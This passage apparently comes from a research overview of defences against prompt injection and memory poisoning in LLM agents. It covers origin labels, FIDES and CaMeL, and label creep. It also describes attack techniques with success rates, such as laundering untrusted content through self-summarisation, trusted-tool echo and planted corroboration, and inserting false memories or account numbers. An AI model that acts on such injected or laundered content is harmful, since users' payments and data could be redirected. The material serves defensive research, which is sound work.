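The effect remained even when the sentences contradicted the preference. After training on paraphrases of sentences such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies" by a teacher that preferred dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins was still 18.1 points higher than after training on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The difference for eagles was 12.8 points. The neutral paraphrases had no significant effect, so frequent mentions of the animals can't explain the result.

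This is consistent with the data processing inequality. The student had no other access to the teacher's preference, so the paraphrases must have contained information about it, presumably in the choice of words. Each paraphrase could contain very little. Suppose a phrase appears in 51% of one teacher's paraphrases and 49% of another's. A reader with one paraphrase could identify the teacher only 51% of the time, but a reader who counted the phrase in 10,000 of them would be right about 98% of the time. Gisler and colleagues looked for words that the dolphin-loving teacher used unusually often and found no obvious clue. "Wave", for instance, appeared five times in its paraphrases and once in the neutral teacher's.

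However, the student acquired the preference by training on the data, which changed its weights. An agent that reads a summary or memory note in its context doesn't retrain on it, so these results don't show that a rewritten note can pass hidden preferences to the next agent. They matter more for developers who train models on text written by other models.

The evidence also comes mostly from teachers and students that share a base model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found only weak transfer between different base models. Other researchers had reported stronger transfer between models through ordinary answers to questions. But follow-up work found subtle traces of the transferred preference in those answers, and people and model judges could often spot these traces.

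The training method also matters a great deal. Feng and colleagues trained students on number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time when training adjusted only a very small set of added parameters, but 3% of the time when training adjusted the whole model. The same training data can therefore have almost no effect in one setup and a large effect in another, and no inspection of the text would reveal this difference. Gisler and colleagues suggest that developers track which model produced their training data and test that model directly for unwanted traits.

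## Can labels kept outside the model stay reliable at any depth?

An origin label shows which channel a record came through, even when the text doesn't show whether a supplier or an attacker wrote it. Under the right conditions, the label stays reliable no matter how many times models rewrite the text.

### Why conservative propagation works at any depth

Suppose every item has a label, either T for trusted or U for untrusted. Under conservative propagation, a model's output gets a U if anything the model read had a U. The rule misses nothing if three conditions hold:

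- Data reaches models and tools only through the platform, which keeps each item's label with it.
- Every untrusted source gets a U when it enters.
- Nobody wrongly changes a U to a T.

The proof is by induction on depth. At depth 0, the source has a U because the platform labelled it correctly on entry. Suppose every item k hops from an untrusted source has a U. An item one hop further on is the output of a model that read one of those items. The platform handled that input and has its label on record, so it gives the output a U, and nobody wrongly removes it. Items at every depth therefore have a U. In the product rule, recall per hop is 1, so recall after K hops is 1^K = 1.

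In the Northgate example, the labels would be:

| Item | What the model had read | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | (arrives through the fetch tool) | U |
| Summary | User's request (T), page (U) | U |
| Memory note | Summary (U) | U |
| Brief | New request (T), note (U) | U |
| Email | Brief (U) | U |

The words "according to the directory" still disappear at hop 2, but the email gets a U anyway. The rule also covers control influence, except when a page leads an agent to do nothing. If the false report about Northgate's safety certificate causes the agent to order from the rival, the order gets a U because the model that wrote it had read something derived from the page.

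### How FIDES and CaMeL enforce labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that applies this rule and which Cai and colleagues later used as a baseline for NeuroTaint. FIDES gives a model's response the combined label of the whole conversation, and it gives a tool's result the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may read.

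Before each tool call, a program checks these labels against a policy. One policy allows consequential actions, such as payments, only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. Another allows a message to go only to people who may read all the data it is based on.

With these rules alone, reading one web page would label the whole conversation U and block every later payment. FIDES avoids this by putting untrusted results in variables. The model that plans the agent's actions receives only a variable's name, so its conversation stays trusted. If the task requires reading the contents, a second model with no access to tools reads them, and its output goes into a new variable with the same label.

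*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces this arrangement to the Dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, and notes that CaMeL uses it too. CaMeL runs the agent's plan in an interpreter that attaches permissions to individual values. When Fei and colleagues tested CaMeL after compaction, attacks succeeded in 3 of 36 banking runs.

A planner whose conversation is kept clean can still send false data in its messages. In the Northgate case, a FIDES planner could fetch the page into a variable, have the second model extract the account number, and email the result to the accounts department. The decision to send the email and the choice of recipient would both be trusted. Costa and colleagues suggest a message policy that checks only those two things, so it would let the false account number through. A policy that also checks the message body would stop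 it.

### What the checks cost

Costa and colleagues measured how many ordinary tasks an agent completed in AgentDojo's four simulated environments when nobody attacked it. These are the results with GPT-4o:

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 84% |
| Basic, with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 42% |
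| FIDES, no checks | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% | 61% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 50% |

GPT-4o lost 23 of the 34 points between the top and bottom rows before any policy check, mainly because it had trouble using the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES without checks did only about 6% worse than the basic planner. Both models are old, and newer ones probably handle variables better still.

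Even a better model can't avoid every refusal, because many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, and the policy is meant to prevent that. In 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads.

With the checks on, the researchers counted no successful attacks, compared with 152 against the basic planner without them. But the researchers assigned the label U to every data field that an AgentDojo attack uses, so the entry labels were correct by design. Their count also excludes attacks that change a text without changing the agent's plan or leaking data, such as one that puts a false account number in the body of an email.

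### When labels end with the session

The induction fails if a label disappears between sessions. Suppose Monday's session saves the Northgate note as plain text. On Thursday, the note has no label, and if the platform treats the agent's own notes as trusted, the account number starts a new chain labeled T. Denning described the same leak between two processes in 1976.

*Flowsh* (2026), which describes a command shell for agents, prevents this by storing a label with each file and adding it to the label of any command that reads the file. Files without a stored label get a default that the operator chooses. *SPA* (2026) does the same for the items an agent keeps between requests. It also labels the control flow, so an action inside an "if" takes the label of the data that decided the "if".

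### Three ways to launder a label

A stored label can still fail if it depends on something an attacker can change. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways to make untrusted content look trusted:

- **Self-summarisation:** the agent rewrites a web page as its own note, and the link to the page disappears.
- **Trusted-tool echo:** a trusted tool returns the attacker's content. For example, a company's document converter receives the directory page and returns the same account number.
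- **Manufactured corroboration:** the attacker plants the same false number in several places, so that the sources appear to agree.

Louck calls a defence malleable if any sequence of these steps can raise an item's authority without real approval from a trusted party. Three theorems follow, all about a small formal model of an agent's memory:

1. Any defence that decides from an item's content, or from a derivation link that can be inferred from content, is malleable and allows an unsafe action.
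2. If the system doesn't record each item's origin when it writes the item, an unsafe action is possible.
3. A system that ties authority to origin, and raises it only with approval from independent trusted parties or the user, is safe.

The model has three memory slots and at most two sessions, and it requires two independent approvals. A program checked every state the model could reach, 3,270 of them for the third theorem. It also confirmed that every possible step from a state satisfying the safety conditions leads to another such state. Louck argues by hand that this second result doesn't depend on the number of memories or sessions, but hasn't yet produced a fully computer-checked proof for models of unlimited size.

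The second theorem shows that Louck's design needs origin labels, but it doesn't rule out other designs that work without them. The third theorem assumes that a paraphrase edits an existing item and leaves its origin unchanged. A real agent writes a new note, so the monitor has to know which sources the note came from. The safe option is to label the note with every source the agent had read, which is conservative propagation again.

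All the guarantees also depend on authenticated channels. The monitor must be able to verify that a message came from the user or from a particular tool, for instance by checking the tool's signature on its response.

### Restoring trust

In Louck's system, content from untrusted sources can inform an answer but can't authorise a consequential action. The system lifts this restriction if at least two independent trusted parties, such as an internal supplier register and the bank, confirm the value. It also lifts the restriction if the user approves the exact action, including the payee and the amount, and each approval works only once.

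Suppose Northgate really had changed banks. The bank might confirm the new account, but the supplier register would probably still list the old one, so the user would have to approve the payment. Cases like this may be common, but Louck doesn't measure how often routine actions have two independent sources.

Independence matters here for the same reason it does with repeated checks. In one test, an attacker controlled two trusted parties that shared a data provider. A monitor that counted them separately let 67% of attacks through, while one that counted them as a single source let through none. When the attacker controlled two independent parties, 67% of attacks succeeded unless the system required a third party.

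The two-source rule also has a gap because it applies only when an untrusted item in memory supports the value. In Louck's published procedure, a value that comes straight from a trusted tool needs no second source. If an agent writes the false number into the supplier register in one call and looks up Northgate in another, the lookup has only trusted inputs and could return the number as trusted. The FIDES rule covers this case in theory, because it also gives a tool's result the labels of the stored data the tool may read.

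Louck compared five defences on eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed without two sources or user approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Trust score based on content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Derivation links | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Labels within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
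| Louck's system | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every defence allowed all the legitimate actions that two trusted sources confirmed. The fourth row is a stand-in that Louck wrote in the style of CaMeL and FIDES, and it treats stored memory as clean. Louck didn't test either of those systems.

Each defence in this comparison is a fixed rule, so the models affect only how often the agent attempts the attacker's action. The zeros follow from the design and show that the rule worked as intended in these scenarios. A more realistic test used Mem0, a memory framework that rewrites what it stores. Attacks succeeded in half of 96 runs with no defence and in none with Louck's system, because it stored the origin labels separately from the text.

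Louck also tried a stricter version of the derivation links that refuses whenever an item's history is unclear. It stopped self-summarisation, which had succeeded 78% of the time in that test, but trusted-tool echo still worked 74% of the time. The stricter version also blocked every legitimate action whose history was unclear.

### Matching a memory's source to an action's risk

The firewall in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* uses the stored source details to rank memories by origin. Unknown origins rank lowest, followed by external content, trusted tools and the user's history, with content the user has confirmed and system settings at the top. A claim in a memory that comes from several sources gets the lowest rank among them.

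Each kind of action then needs a minimum rank. An agent may use external content to look something up, but needs the user's history to navigate to a site and the user's confirmation to buy something or change a password. The note about Northgate could therefore help the agent find the company but couldn't authorise a payment by itself.

To decide which memories support an action, the firewall looks for explicit references and then for matching details, such as the same account number. If several memories match, it uses the lowest rank among them. This keeps an unrelated web page from blocking a payment, as it would under conservative propagation, but a missed match could hide the untrusted source.

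When Qwen2.5-14B wrote the memories, attacks succeeded 93% of the time without a defence, and a filter for injected prompts made no difference. A content filter reduced this to 20% on one set of cases, but it also blocked half of the actions the user had confirmed and had no effect on cases written to be less obvious. The firewall allowed no unauthorised high-risk actions as long as the stored details were intact.

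### Carrying the user's own words

The compaction problem calls for protecting the trusted text instead of marking the untrusted text. Fei and colleagues' gate passes only the user's messages to the policy writer. When each message arrives, the platform attaches a code computed from the message and a secret key, so nobody without the key can alter the message undetected or forge a new one.

During compaction, a program copies these messages unchanged and signs the complete list in order. Before a model writes the policy, the gate checks every code and the order and number of the messages. If a check fails, the policy allows no actions.

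The codes alone wouldn't stop an attacker who can edit a saved session from repeating an old payment request or deleting a later cancellation, because the remaining messages would still have valid codes. In all 76 test sessions, a version of the gate that didn't check the number of messages accepted a list with a later message missing, while the full gate rejected every such list.

This system refuses an action when a code is lost, whereas a lost taint label lets an action through. With the gate, errors in transit therefore cause interruptions instead of security failures.

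Fei and colleagues ran 40 attacked sessions with GPT-4o mini as the agent. With the summary in the user role and no gate, 7 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 9 of the users' tasks. With the gate and the summary marked as a tool result, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed 19 tasks. But marking the summary as a tool result without the gate worked almost as well, since no attacks succeeded and the agent completed 18 tasks.

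The gate matters more when a request depends on an earlier one. If the user gives the landlord's account and later says only "pay this month's rent", a policy based on the second message alone can't specify the payee. In the rent experiment, such policies left the payee unspecified every time. With both messages, GPT-5.5 identified the right account every time.

### Label creep

Conservative propagation has perfect recall, but it causes label creep. Suppose 5% of the items agents read are untrusted, and an agent reads 30 items before writing a note. If the items are independent, 79% of such notes (1 − 0.95³⁰) get a U. If a later agent reads three of these notes, its output gets a U 99% of the time, so the labels no longer separate risky outputs from safe ones.

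DAPLab's *Information Flow Control* (2026) calls label creep "taint explosion". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes propagation through language models as an open problem. Label creep is also why the basic planner with checks completed so few Slack tasks.

### Labelling only the inputs that mattered

Permissive propagation tries to remove labels that an output doesn't need. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, do this in four steps:

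1. The model answers using all the documents.
2. The system removes the documents with the most restrictive labels and measures how likely the model would be to give the same answer without them.
3. If the answer's score falls by no more than a chosen amount λ, the system accepts the smaller set.
4. The model writes a new answer from the smaller set, and this answer gets only that set's labels.

The last step makes the label safe. If the system wrongly decides the directory page didn't matter, the new summary won't contain the page's account number. The user gets a worse summary, but nothing from the page is labeled T. RTBAS, the tracker from Zhong and colleagues, gets similar protection by hiding what its screener leaves out. Some information still leaks in Siddiqui and colleagues' method, because the untrusted documents affect whether the system uses the smaller set.

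If a system keeps the original answer and only changes its label, the test for influence can again miss at each hop. After a miss, the false account number would remain in a summary marked T. If the test has a recall of 0.95 at each hop, the U label again reaches the email only 81% of the time. MemLineage's threshold has this weakness.

*GIF* (2026) proposes measuring how strongly each part of the input shifts the model's output, then deciding whether the flow is large enough to act on. This is more informative than a yes-or-no label, but any cutoff could let small flows through. Those flows can be important, as in the account number example, where four digits can matter more than pages of other text.

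Siddiqui and colleagues' method found exactly the right label in at least 75% of cases on each of three datasets. In tests on agent conversations, its label was less restrictive in more than 85% of cases than the label from a baseline that asked the model which one to use. The extra checks take time, and Zhong and colleagues estimate that a system with four to six levels of labels would need 16 to 64 more model calls for each answer.

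### A correct label on a false statement

Even a perfect origin label doesn't show whether a statement is true. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this by adding 360 false memories to a question-answering benchmark, where they made up 1.2% of the stored text. One listed a user as having 15 Spotify playlists instead of the true 20. The memories contained no instructions, and all were correctly labeled untrusted.

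Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy on 120 questions fell from 85% to 30%. A screening system that caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in another test rejected none of the 360 memories. It would have needed the correct number of playlists to recognise the false one.

The memory system also used the labels when it ranked search results. It added a bonus for trusted content to a score for similarity to the question. Let w_t be the weight on trust and w_s the weight on similarity. Ordinary trusted memories scored 0.7 higher on trust than untrusted ones, so an untrusted memory could outrank one if its similarity was higher by more than

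0.7 × w_t / w_s

With the default weights of 0.15 and 0.60, this margin was 0.175. The false memories reused the question's wording, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, so the labels made almost no difference. Karunanidhi then raised the margin to 0.544 and compared three collections of memories:

| Stored memories | Accuracy ignoring labels | Accuracy with higher trust weight |
|---|---|---|
| False ones untrusted, everything else trusted | 30% | 48% |
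| False ones and some harmless ones untrusted | 32% | 70% |
| No false ones, but the correct answers untrusted | 86% | 4% |

In the last row, the system found none of the memories it needed for any question. The 70% in the middle row is probably too optimistic, because the harmless untrusted memories never contained an answer and removing them made the search easier. About 94% of the untrusted memories in that collection were harmless, so the "untrusted" label was a poor sign that a memory was false.

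Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text can be untrusted, instead of lowering the untrusted text's score, but hasn't tested this. The limit would keep some untrusted evidence available without letting it crowd out everything else. However, the limit wouldn't show whether the account number in a trade directory was correct.

### Where errors can still enter

With origin labels, errors come from a few identifiable places instead of from every rewrite. Suppose the platform labels 99% of untrusted sources correctly, two later decisions to clear an item are each right 98% of the time, and a reviewer stops 90% of the bad actions that remain flagged. If these rates are conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, the system stops

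0.99 × 0.98² × 0.90 = 86%

of bad actions, whether the chain has four hops or forty. But if there is a clearance decision at every hop, depth matters again, and after ten hops only 82% of labels survive the clearances alone.

Entry labels are hardest to get right when people move text outside the platform. If someone in the accounts department copies Northgate's number from the email into a new request, the platform receives it as the user's own words. Fei and colleagues' gate would then protect the number, because it treats anything a user pastes as coming from that user.

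Deciding whether to clear content as trusted can bring back the detection problem that origin labels were meant to avoid. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could mark a document as trusted after a prompt injection classifier has checked it. Under that rule, Karunanidhi's screening system would have cleared all 360 false memories.

FIDES can also clear answers that are too short to contain an instruction. For example, a policy may let the planner act on a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted page, since that limits the page's influence to one bit. This blocks most injected instructions, but a false answer can still mislead the planner if the question is whether Northgate has lost its safety certificate.

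**Unmonitored channels** include the agent's choice of actions. FIDES guarantees only that data doesn't flow directly to the wrong place, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn something about private data. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive to be practical. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tracks control flow and argues that ignoring it is most dangerous in systems where data can easily become instructions.

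Human approval gets less reliable as requests become more frequent. Zhong and colleagues warn that constant prompts can lead people to approve harmful actions without thinking or to stop using the system. Label creep makes this worse because most of the requests will concern harmless actions. Louck ties each approval to an exact payee and amount, which prevents an attacker from changing the payment afterwards, but the person approving it still has to find out whether account 4471 belongs to Northgate.
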